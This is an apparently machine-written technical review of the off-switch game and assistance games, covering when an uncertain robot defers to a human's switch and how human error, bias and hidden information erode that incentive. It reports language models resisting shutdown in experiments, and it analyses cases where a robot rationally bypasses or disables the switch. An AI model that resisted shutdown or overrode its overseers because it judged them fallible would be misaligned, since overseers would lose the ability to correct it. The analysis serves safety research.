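# The off-switch game with fallible humans and mistaken robots

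## The off-switch game and why an uncertain robot defers

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a person, a machine and a switch that turns the machine off. The machine can disable the switch, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would choose not to. The machine has to be unsure what the person wants, and it has to treat the person's use of the switch as evidence of what they want. If both conditions hold, and the person makes no mistakes, the machine never gains by disabling the switch. Later papers have mostly kept the game and removed its conditions one at a time. The literature calls the person H, for human, and the machine R, for robot, though R can stand for any autonomous system.

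### The shutdown problem

Alan Turing raised the idea of switching off a misbehaving machine in a radio talk as early as 1951, but a machine that can plan may have a reason to prevent this. Whatever its goal, it can usually make more progress while it is running, so staying on becomes a subgoal even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. As Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down on request, do not try to prevent the request, and are otherwise good at what they do.

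Shutdown is a crude form of correction, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had something broader in view. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which takes at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
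4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Soares and his co-authors then tried to write a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, and whose average score the agent maximises) that would secure the shutdown part alone. The natural attempt gives the agent its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button, and a separate utility for shutting down if somebody does. If shutting down scores too low relative to the ordinary utility, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it scores too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, for example by doing some harm. Balancing the scores leaves the agent indifferent, which removes its reason to disable the button but gives it no reason to keep the button working.

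*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists two other approaches alongside indifference. One is to build agents that behave as if shutdown would never happen. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its own reward function, and the off-switch game is the main model of this approach.

Researchers disagree about how strongly real systems would resist shutdown. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many final goals, and that if respect for human preferences is among them, staying on may not serve the goals as a whole. The experiments he reviews do not settle the question. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this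 to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, eliminated the resistance in three models by spelling out how to comply, which looks more like confusion over instructions than a will to survive. The off-switch game does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. It is a way to study which final goal a designer could give an agent so that it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

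### Learning what someone wants

The goal it proposes is to satisfy H's preferences without knowing in advance what they are. R therefore has to learn them, and the standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and finds behaviour that earns a high score. IRL instead starts from a record of someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour maximises, assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so.

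Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in using IRL by itself. First, a robot that watches H make her morning coffee and adopts her reward function will want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. This fault is easy to fix. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. She doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate, because that wouldn't get the cup made any faster.

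Their alternative is a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the first form of what researchers now call an assistance game. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes, a reward function with an unknown parameter θ, a prior distribution over θ and the starting state, and a discount factor for later rewards. H observes θ and R does not. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which is H's. Because R's learning and H's teaching both raise this shared reward, neither has to be programmed in.

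The paper illustrates teaching with an example in which H first makes two items, either two paperclips, two staples or one of each. R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple 1 − θ. To fill in a value, suppose θ is 0.52. Working for herself, H would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. If R reads this as expert behaviour, it concludes that θ is above one half. If it began with all values equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to H. Had she made one of each, R would have concluded that she values both equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses H 0.04 on her own items but gains her 3.2 on R's.

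Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also proved that the best joint strategy requires only the current state and R's belief about θ, not the whole history of play. This turns the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that cannot see part of the world's state. That is why so much of the later analysis depends on what R believes.

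Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, condense the approach into three principles. R's only objective is to realise human preferences; R is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. They add that building a robot on these principles does not guarantee that people can control it. Control depends on whether the robot lets them switch it off.

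### The rules of the game

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. R has one action in mind, and U is the utility of that action to H, where switching R off has utility zero. H is better off with the action if U is positive and with R off if U is negative. H knows U, but R has only a belief about it, represented as a probability distribution over its possible values. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) describe this in standard game-theoretic terms, with Nature drawing U and only H seeing the draw.

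Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that H can't just tell R the number because she can't write down her utility function correctly, as people who give objectives to complex systems generally cannot. She can convey some of it, and R's belief represents the uncertainty that remains.

R moves first. It can act at once and bypass H, for example by disabling the switch. It can defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits, so that H can allow it or switch R off. Or it can switch itself off. H's choice matters only if R defers, and both players receive the same payoff:

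| | H presses the switch | H does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| R defers | 0 | U |
| R acts at once | U | U |
| R switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

H's behaviour enters the analysis through one function, π(U), the probability that she allows the action when its utility to her is U. Deferring then has the expected value E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over R's belief: for each possible U the action goes ahead with probability π(U) and yields U, and otherwise the payoff is zero. If R does not defer, the best it can do is act or switch itself off, whichever it expects to be better, and that is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

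Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

When Δ is positive, R does better by deferring. When Δ is negative, R does better by acting without deferring if E[U] is positive, and by switching itself off if E[U] is negative.

In an example invented for this report, R is tidying H's house and proposes to throw out a box of old papers. There is a 0.8 probability that the papers are clutter and H would be glad to be rid of them, so U is +10. There is a 0.2 probability that they are letters she treasures, so U is −20. H knows which they are.

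- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an H who makes no mistakes is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

So Δ = 8 − 4 = 4. If R didn't ask H, it would throw the box out, and given the odds that would be the right choice. Asking still doubles the expected value, from 4 to 8, because H's veto prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4.

### Theorem 1

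Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose H is rational, meaning that she allows the action whenever U is zero or more and switches R off whenever U is negative. Then Δ is never negative, whatever R believes about U, and it is positive if R assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U.

If H is rational, π(U) is 1 when U ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so π(U)U equals max(U, 0). This is at least U and at least zero for every value of U, so its expectation, E[max(U, 0)], is at least E[U] and at least zero. It is therefore at least max(E[U], 0), which means Δ ≥ 0.

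For the strict part, compare deferring with each alternative separately. Deferring beats acting by the expected size of the losses that H blocks, and it beats switching off by the expected size of the gains that she lets through. Δ is the smaller of the two margins:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

If the action's utility has some probability of being positive and some of being negative, both margins are positive and so is Δ. In the example the margins are 8 and 4. The same formula shows that R has no reason to switch itself off, so the game avoids both failures that Soares and his co-authors ran into when they tried to assign a utility to shutdown, where the robot either resists shutdown or tries to cause it.

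R can reason that if H lets it proceed, the action must be good for her, and if she switches it off, the action must have been bad for her and is better avoided. Even an R that is 99 per cent sure the papers are clutter still does better by asking.

The advantage of deferring can be small, though. At 99 per cent, Δ in the example falls from 4 to 0.2. The paper plots Δ for a normally distributed belief, and it grows with R's uncertainty and shrinks as R's average estimate moves away from zero in either direction. If the belief has standard deviation σ, Δ works out to about 0.4σ when the average estimate is zero, 0.08σ when it is one standard deviation above zero, 0.008σ at two and 0.0004σ at three. The theorem shows that the incentive to defer is positive, but its size depends on R's belief, and a confident R would need only a very small reason not to defer.

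Theorem 1 is a case of a classic theorem in decision theory, which holds that free information never has negative expected value to an agent who can take it into account before deciding. Suppose R could learn for free, before choosing, whether U was positive or negative. It would act if U was positive and switch itself off if U was negative, for an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. R gets the same expected value by deferring to a rational H, so Δ is the value to R of learning the sign of U. When R defers, H makes the decision and R never uses the information itself, but this makes no difference as long as the two want the same thing. The classic theorem has conditions of its own, and an R that doesn't meet them may not defer.

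This also separates the game from the usual treatment of uncertain rewards. In an ordinary Markov decision process, where an agent acts step by step for a reward, an agent that is uncertain about the reward function can replace the candidate functions with their average and behave the same way. An R built like that would value throwing out the box at 4 and throw it out. Averaging is valid only if the agent can never learn more about its reward, and R can learn more by seeing whether someone who knows the reward switches it off.

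Benavoli and his co-authors rebuilt the game to model R's learning explicitly. In their version, R receives a set of H's choices (for example, which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto), fits a statistical model of her utility to them, and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. They recover the original results, which were already proven, and also show where R's uncertainty might come from in practice, because a finite number of choices never fully determines a utility function.

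### Why lightning is different

Suppose now that the thing that might switch R off is a lightning strike. If R waits, the action goes ahead with some fixed probability p, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth p · E[U], and

Δ = p · E[U] − max(E[U], 0)

which is never positive. If E[U] is positive, waiting throws away a share 1 − p of the expected gain. If E[U] is negative, waiting runs a needless risk that a bad action goes ahead. R breaks even only when E[U] is zero, or when p is 0 or 1 and waiting happens to give the same result as R's own best choice.

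Go back to the box of papers and let lightning strike in 20 per cent of cases, exactly as often as a faultless H would press the switch. Waiting is now worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting at once, so Δ is −0.8. With H at the switch it was +4. R goes off equally often in both cases, but H presses in precisely the cases where the papers are letters. An identity from elementary probability separates the two effects:

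E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] · E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

The first term on the right is what a random switch would yield. The covariance measures how closely H's permission tracks the value of the action. It is zero for lightning and 4.8 for the faultless H, which raises the total from 3.2 to 8. R's only reason to defer comes from the covariance, so R could consistently protect itself with a lightning rod while leaving H's switch alone.

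Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors note that if R models H as an ordinary part of the environment that presses the button with a certain frequency, R will treat her presses like lightning striking the button. However uncertain R is about what H wants, that uncertainty gives it no reason to defer unless it also believes that her presses depend on what she wants.

### What the proof assumes

The game covers only a narrow part of corrigibility. Its result concerns whether R tolerates the switch. It also has some bearing on repair, since an R with a positive Δ would give up as much as Δ in utility to repair a broken switch. But R cannot lie to H in this game or build a successor without a switch, so the theorem doesn't cover deception or what happens as the system evolves.

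Within those limits, the argument for deferring requires an H who is both accurate and informed. An accurate H never switches R off when its action is good and never lets a bad action through; any errors directly reduce Δ. An informed H knows what the action will do. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that H in the original game knows everything R knows, which is an odd assumption for the machines people worry about most. A human who wants the right things but cannot see what R sees may switch R off at the wrong moment, and R may know this.

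R's model also has to be correct. The U over which R is uncertain must really be H's utility, and R must be right about how H's choices depend on it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the first version of any advanced system may well contain errors, and that the switch exists for exactly those cases. Soares et al. made a similar objection before the game existed. They describe an agent programmed to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and to find out for itself what that involves. The agent is willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about how to satisfy humans but not about whether that is the right goal, so it treats the programmers' alarm as irrelevant.

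R must also be uncertain about U. If R is sure of U and H is faultless, Δ is exactly zero. R is then indifferent between deferring and not deferring, and any chance that H will get this decision wrong makes it prefer to ignore her. The game keeps R uncertain by making H's decision its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors call this an important limitation, because if R had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that R might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that H's response would teach it her actual preferences.

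The payoff table also assumes that the game lasts one round, so R gives up no later rounds when H switches it off, and that asking carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) identifies both, along with H's rationality, as assumptions whose failure could undo the result. Once R is fairly sure of itself, Δ is so small that even a modest penalty for asking can outweigh it. If interrupting H reduced her payoff by 0.5, the R that was 99 per cent sure about the papers would throw them out without asking her.

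Finally, the game has only one principal (a person on whose behalf R acts), H. The off-switch paper suggests that H could stand for even the whole human race, but the mathematics treats H as one person with one utility function who can press the switch. The paper leaves a second human to future work, and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning likewise leaves open the case of groups whose members have competing objectives. If the box belongs to two people, and one wants the shelf space while the other wants the letters, U has no value until somebody decides how much weight to give each of them.

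## How much human error the incentive to defer survives

Theorem 1 assumes that H is rational, meaning that H never makes the wrong decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that if R is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if this assumption holds.

The result follows from the definition of Δ. If R is certain that U has the value u, there is nothing to average over, and Δ = π(u)u − max(u, 0). That gives two cases:

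- Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u is positive
- Δ = −|u|π(u) if u is negative

Neither can be above zero. Δ reaches zero only if H is sure to allow the good action or sure to stop the bad one, and any chance of a slip makes it negative. (The paper appears to print these two cases the wrong way round. Read literally, its formula would keep Δ at zero or above however badly H chose, which contradicts the corollary.)

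Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors illustrate this with a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. They argue that a responsible car would not point out its off switch to the child. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly work out what, let alone respond sensibly. They add that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning ability, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

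The example is persuasive because everyone agrees with the car that toddlers are unreliable. But Δ depends only on what R believes about U and H, and R may be wrong about both. Benavoli and colleagues point out that their version of the corollary requires only that R's belief has no spread, not that it is true. A car that was wrongly certain of its route and wrongly believed its adult passengers were as unreliable as toddlers would hide the switch from them too.

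An R that is less than certain can put up with some mistakes. To see how many, return to the two margins of which Δ is the smaller. For any belief and any H, fallible or not, they are the two terms here:

Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] }

Deferring has a positive margin over acting when the actions that H would stop are bad for her on average, and over switching off when the actions that she would allow are good on average. So H can make some mistakes, as long as they don't outweigh her correct decisions.

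### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

The paper models a fallible H as a noisily rational human, who errs more often when less is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β measures the noise, in the same units as U. If the action is worth nothing to her, she allows it half the time. If it is worth β, she allows it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 3β, 95 per cent. As β approaches zero, her behaviour approaches that of the faultless H of Theorem 1. As β grows without limit, the probability that she allows the action approaches 50 per cent, whatever it is worth to her.

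In the earlier example, the box of old papers has a 0.8 probability of being clutter (+10 if R throws it out) and a 0.2 probability of being treasured letters (−20). If β is 10, H wrongly keeps the clutter 27 per cent of the time and wrongly lets the letters go 12 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 5.4, against 4 for acting at once, so R still defers. R stops deferring when β reaches about 19, at which point H is wrong about clutter 37 per cent of the time and about letters 26 per cent of the time.

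For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove a general formula, their Theorem 2:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is the event that H corrects R by overriding its best guess. She does this by stopping the action if μ is positive and allowing it if μ is negative. The term |μ|Pr(C) is the expected utility these corrections would lose if they were as unrelated to U as a lightning strike.

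The other term is what H's judgement is worth. π′ is the slope of her policy, or how much more likely she is to allow the action when its utility rises slightly. For a normal belief, σ²E[π′] equals the covariance between her permission and U, the same quantity that separated H from the lightning strike. R can have a reason to defer only if this term is positive, so H must, on average over R's belief, be less likely to press the switch as U rises. (One step of the printed proof also swaps its two cases, but the theorem is correct.)

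For a noisily rational H, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β. The factor π(1 − π) is the variance of her yes-or-no decision, which is close to zero when R can predict what she will do. An H who nearly always presses the switch therefore gives R little reason to defer to her. An H with a large β is hard to predict because she is erratic, but dividing by β makes the average slope small despite the high variance.

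The belief about the box has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. If R held a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation, and β were 5, the two terms would be 3.74 and 1.57, and Δ would be about 2.2. If H made no errors, Δ would be 3.05.

A negative Δ leads R to bypass the off switch only if μ is positive, because R then acts without asking. If μ is negative, R switches itself off. In practice, μ is likely to be positive, since a useful robot mostly proposes actions that it thinks will help. If μ is exactly zero, R expects acting and switching off to be equally good, so it defers however noisy H is, unless her choice is a pure coin toss.

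Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors plotted the boundary between deferring and not deferring but gave no formula for it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, supply one. For a normal belief and a noisily rational H, Δ is zero or more if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

This follows from comparing two sets of odds. Suppose μ is positive and an action is worth either +x or −x to H. Under R's belief, the odds that it is worth +x are exp(2μx/σ²) to 1. The odds that H judges it correctly are exp(x/β) to 1. H's odds are higher when 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ², whatever the value of x. R therefore defers exactly when it thinks H is better than R at judging whether the action is good.

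With μ at 4 and σ at 12, the limit on β is 18, close to the 19 for the two-valued belief about the box. An H with a β of 18 is wrong 36 per cent of the time about an action worth 10 to her, so R tolerates a good deal of error here. But the limit depends on σ², so it falls quickly as R becomes more certain.

A designer might try to raise the limit by making R less certain than the evidence warrants, since doubling σ allows four times as much noise. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors examined this in a version of the game where R gets a noisy observation of H's preference and the designer can program R to treat the observation as noisier than it is. This raises Δ, as intended, but R creates the most value for H when its uncertainty matches the true uncertainty. Past that point, extra deference reduces the value she gets, because R ignores useful information about what she wants. The loss is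 larger when R has more actions to choose among, because an R that is too uncertain about H's preferences cannot identify which action is worth proposing.

### A human with a randomly reversed utility function

Wängberg and colleagues set out to analyze the game without assuming that beliefs are normal or that human errors follow that particular curve. They also objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory requires rational players and H is only noisily rational.

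They avoid this problem by treating an erring human as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed. Suppose H makes the right choice with probability q. She has only two options, so her wrong choice is the one that someone with the opposite preferences would make. She is therefore equivalent to a player who maximises her true utility with probability q and its negative with probability 1 − q. Nature first draws U, then draws which of the two players R will face, and R sees neither draw. R has the same interests as the player with the true utility function, and is in a zero-sum game with the other.

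Benavoli and colleagues call this artificial, because people who make mistakes are not trying to minimise their own utility. The assumption is odd as psychology, but the calculation needs only the probability of a wrong choice. They also object, more fairly, that R learns nothing about H's preferences in this model and simply starts with a belief about them.

Wängberg and his co-authors reduce R's problem to five statistics:

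- P, the probability that U is zero or more
- e₊, the average value of U when it is zero or more
- e₋, the average value of U when it is negative
- q₊, the probability that H judges correctly when U is zero or more
- q₋, the probability that H judges correctly when U is negative

If R defers, the action goes ahead in two situations. Either it is good and H rightly allows it, or it is bad and H wrongly allows it. In every other case the payoff is zero. So deferring is worth

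P · q₊ · e₊ + (1 − P)(1 − q₋) · e₋

Theorem 9 of the paper has q₋ where this formula has 1 − q₋, although the paper's proof uses the correct term. For the box and a faultless H, the printed version would make deferring worth 8 − 4 = 4, no better than acting, when the correct value is 8.

Acting is worth P · e₊ + (1 − P) · e₋. Subtracting the value of deferring shows that R prefers acting when

P(1 − q₊) · e₊ + (1 − P) · q₋ · e₋ > 0

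The first term is the expected gain that H would wrongly block, and the second, negative term is the expected loss that she would rightly block. The condition printed as Corollary 10 can never hold, because both its terms are zero or negative. It would imply that R never prefers acting to deferring, even when H is always wrong.

If H is equally reliable about clutter and letters, the correct formula gives deferring on the box a value of 8q − 4(1 − q) = 12q − 4, where q is the probability that she is right. Acting is worth 4, so R defers only if q is greater than two thirds. Δ is 2.8 if H is right 90 per cent of the time and −0.8 if she is right 60 per cent of the time, in which case R throws the box out without asking her.

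R defers to H when she is right 70 per cent of the time, even though its own guess, that the papers are clutter, is right 80 per cent of the time, because R loses more by acting on a wrong guess than it gains by acting on a right one. Acting has an expected gain of 8 and an expected loss of 4, so if each outcome is weighted by its stakes, R is right only 8/12, or two thirds, of the time. H has to be right more often than that for R to defer. In general, her accuracy has to exceed the larger of the expected gain and the expected loss, divided by their sum. This threshold is never less than one half, and it would be 98 per cent if R were 99 per cent sure that the papers were clutter.

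Wängberg and his co-authors overstate their result when they say that their five statistics determine R's choice for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error. The formula multiplies the average value of a good action by the probability that H allows it, which is valid only if her reliability doesn't vary with how good the action is.

Suppose clearing out the clutter is worth either +1 or +19, with equal probability, so the average is still +10. H always recognises the letters, but she is right about only half of the clutter. If she allows the +19 cases and blocks the +1 cases, deferring is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 19 = 7.6 and R defers. If she does the reverse, deferring is worth only 0.4 and R acts without asking. All five statistics are the same in both cases, so the formula gives a value of 4 for each. A noisily rational human, who is more reliable when more is at stake, also violates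 this condition. At a β of about 19, where R is about to stop deferring to her, she is right about the box only 65 per cent of the time overall. This is slightly below two thirds because more of her errors fall on the side where less is at stake.

### Stopping too much and allowing too much

Keeping q₊ and q₋ separate lets us ask whether R bypasses H because she stops good actions or because she allows bad ones. For the box, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of the clutter she wrongly keeps reduces the value of deferring by 0.8, and the same increase in the share of the letters she wrongly lets go reduces it by 0.4.

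| H's behaviour | Clutter wrongly kept | Letters wrongly let go | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 0% | 8 | 4 |
| Errs a tenth of the time | 10% | 10% | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 | −2 |
| Allows everything | 0% | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| Catches all letters, keeps most clutter | 60% | 0% | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Stops everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | −4 |

An H who allows everything is useless as a safeguard, but she gives R no reason to bypass her. When she allows a bad action, the outcome is the same as if R had acted without deferring. Her permission can therefore cancel the benefit of her veto and leave R indifferent between deferring and acting, but it cannot make deferring worse.

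When H stops good actions, however, R can lose its incentive to defer, because it could have had those gains by acting without her. An H who saves every letter still loses R's deference if she also keeps more than half of the clutter. Her caution may be reasonable, since losing a letter harms her twice as much as clearing a box helps her. But R's calculation includes that harm, and R still expects to do better without her.

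When H wrongly allows bad actions, she indirectly weakens R's incentive to defer, because deferring then has less benefit to offset her unnecessary stops. If H keeps a tenth of the clutter, R defers only as long as H lets go of fewer than 80 per cent of the letters. If H makes no unnecessary stops, there is no such limit.

All this applies when R's alternative to asking is to act. If E[U] is negative, R's alternative is to switch itself off, and its reason not to ask is that the human might allow bad actions, rather than that the human might stop good ones. Not asking is also a less serious failure in this case, because R ends up switched off.

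People who are unsure whether a machine is doing harm may reasonably prefer to stop it and look. In the off-switch game, this habit gives R a reason to disable the switch if R knows about the habit and is confident enough in its proposals.

### Learning from a human who cannot always tell the options apart

Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, in which R learns from H's choices, also allows for human error. It is a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts on it. H's private information is her utility function and the noise in her choices, and her message is a list of those choices. R fits a Gaussian process to the list, which is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and how uncertain the estimate is at each point. R is considering whether to replace the status quo with something new, such as replacing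 the best risotto recipe H knows with an untried one. If R defers, H makes the final choice, a step that ordinary signalling games don't have.

H is boundedly rational, which means that she chooses rationally within the limits of her abilities. In the first version, random noise is added to the utility of each option before she compares them, so she is unreliable when the options are nearly equal and dependable when they are far apart. The same noise affects the choices that R learns from, and both players know how large it tends to be. Benavoli and his co-authors prove four results:

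| | R is certain of H's utility | R is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| H is rational | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
| H's choices are noisy | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal only if its expected value is at least that of the better alternative |

From this they conclude that, when H is boundedly rational, R's uncertainty is necessary for it to leave the switch alone. The last entry in the table shows that uncertainty is not sufficient. R still has to compare its uncertainty with H's noise, as in Theorem 2.

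In their second version, H's limits are systematic rather than random. If the utilities of two options differ by less than a fixed amount, she cannot tell them apart and picks both. Otherwise she chooses correctly. Picking both doesn't lead to a single outcome, so R's payoff from deferring becomes a pair of values, one for each option, each reduced by a small penalty for H's imprecision. R then needs a rule for comparing a pair of values with a single one. Under one rule, deferring is optimal if the lower of its two expected values is at least as good as R's best alternative, while a more lenient rule requires this only of the higher value.

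Benavoli and his co-authors also conclude from this version that uncertainty is necessary, but their own proposition qualifies this. If R is certain of H's utility and the options are far enough apart for H to distinguish, R knows that H will not fail here, even though she is fallible in general. Deferring is then as good as R's best alternative, so R has no positive reason to defer. Corollary 1 is therefore about whether H will get the present decision right, not whether she is rational in general.

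In a third version, H has several utilities, so one recipe might be better than another for taste but worse for health. Some alternative always beats deferring if R is certain and H's choices are noisy, but no alternative does if R is uncertain and H is rational. Many pairs of options are incomparable here, which leaves R undecided between them. The authors expect such an R to defer more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they do not prove it.

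They also consider the case where each message lowers H's payoff. Deferring requires one more message, so its benefit must exceed the loss from that message, and an R with no uncertainty never defers, even to an H who makes no mistakes. This loss and human error therefore combine to weaken the incentive to defer. In the box example, an H who is right 70 per cent of the time leaves R with a Δ of only 0.4. If interrupting her lowered her payoff by 0.5, R would act without asking. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the machine for communicating with them.

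To see how the results would work with real learning methods, Benavoli and his co-authors ran 1,000 simulations. In each one they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy choices from it, and had R decide using four statistical methods. One method produced only a single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and R never deferred when using it. The other three methods represented uncertainty, and R made similar decisions with each of them.

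The paper concludes that designers should not build such systems on models that ignore uncertainty. That is sound advice if R makes decisions in this way, but the simulations add little evidence for it, because the paper had already proved that an R with no uncertainty cannot defer to a noisy H in this model. The simulated choices also contained exactly the noise that the model assumes, so they cannot show how R would fare with real people's choices.

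### Random error and systematic bias

Random error is a reasonable model of carelessness and close calls, but a poor model of bias, which pushes a person's mistakes in one direction or concentrates them on certain subjects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that human decision-making is hard to model and that they consider "only a very simple kind of suboptimality". They do not test their model of error against data from people, and neither do Wängberg and colleagues or Benavoli and colleagues.

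A noisily rational H is as likely to stop an action worth +10 as to allow one worth −10. The threshold that Agrawal and colleagues prove depends on this symmetry, which does not hold for a timid person.

Suppose H makes no random errors but dislikes change, so she stops every action worth less to her than some amount t. With the normal belief that has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, R defers until t reaches about 14.6 and bypasses her above that. At that threshold she stops 81 per cent of what R proposes, and more than half of her stops are mistakes. R defers up to that point because the harm she prevents outweighs the benefit she blocks. Now suppose H is too trusting and stops only actions worth less than −t. R never gains by bypassing her, however large t is, because everything she stops is bad. No value of β can represent either version of H. The five statistics can at least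 show which way her errors lean, because they count mistakes about good and bad actions separately.

R may also be able to predict where H's mistakes will fall. Suppose H is right about four boxes in five. If her errors are random, Δ is 12 × 0.8 − 8 = 1.6 for every box. Now suppose her average accuracy is the same, but she is always wrong about boxes from her mother's house and always right about the rest. Her mother's boxes make up a fifth of the total and are as likely as any others to contain letters. If R can't tell where a box came from, Δ is still 1.6 and R asks about all of them. If it can tell, and knows about her bias, Δ is 4 for the ordinary boxes and −8 for her mother's, so R defers to her on the ordinary boxes and throws out her mother's without asking.

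This could be what a good assistant ought to do, for the same reason as with the toddler in the car. But R would have to know that H's choices about those boxes are mistakes, and it can't learn that from how she uses the switch. A timid H who stops everything worth less than 14.6 to her presses the switch in the same cases as an unbiased H to whom every action is worth 14.6 less. R may have a reason to overrule the timid H, but it never has one to overrule the unbiased H. All of these models avoid this problem by starting R with a correct account of how H errs.

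## Humans who lack information and robots that doubt their own learning

H can make the wrong decision without reasoning badly. Suppose R has looked inside the box of old papers and H has not. H half remembers putting her letters there, so she tells R to leave the box alone, which is the right choice given what she knows. Because the box actually holds only clutter, her veto loses her the same 10 that a careless veto would. Hearing what R saw would be enough to correct her, whereas a careless H would need better judgement.

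Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the opposite case in a footnote. R might know H's utility function exactly but lack a fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. An off switch would therefore be useful even on a robot with nothing left to learn about her preferences. In their game, though, only H has private information. The partially observable off-switch game, by Garber and colleagues, lets both players have it.

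### A rational human whom R should bypass

The game begins with a random draw of the state of the world. H and R each receive an observation that depends on the state but may reveal only part of it. The moves are the same as in the original game, and the shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Both players know the rules and the probabilities, but not each other's observation. As before, H is rational, asking her does not reduce the payoff, and there is only one round.

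A policy for R or H is a rule that assigns a choice to each observation that player might receive. An optimal policy pair has the highest expected payoff of any pair. This treats H and R as a team that could agree on its policies beforehand. H knows which observations lead R to ask, so she can draw conclusions from being asked.

In the paper's main example, H wants R to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. R has a piece of code that suits either the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), and only R knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code the payoff is zero, and otherwise it is:

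| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always defers, H learns nothing from being asked. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she stops it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If R instead runs legacy code at once and defers only when it has modern code, while H keeps to the same rule, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and his co-authors show that no pair of strategies does better, so in optimal play R bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

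When R has legacy code, deferring is worth (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 and acting is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so Δ is −1.5. H blocks the case worth 3 and allows the case worth −1, so her choice gives the worse outcome in both cases. Stopping R at random half the time would do better, with an expected value of 0.5. H has still made no mistake, because she can't see which kind of code R has and her rule is right on average over both kinds.

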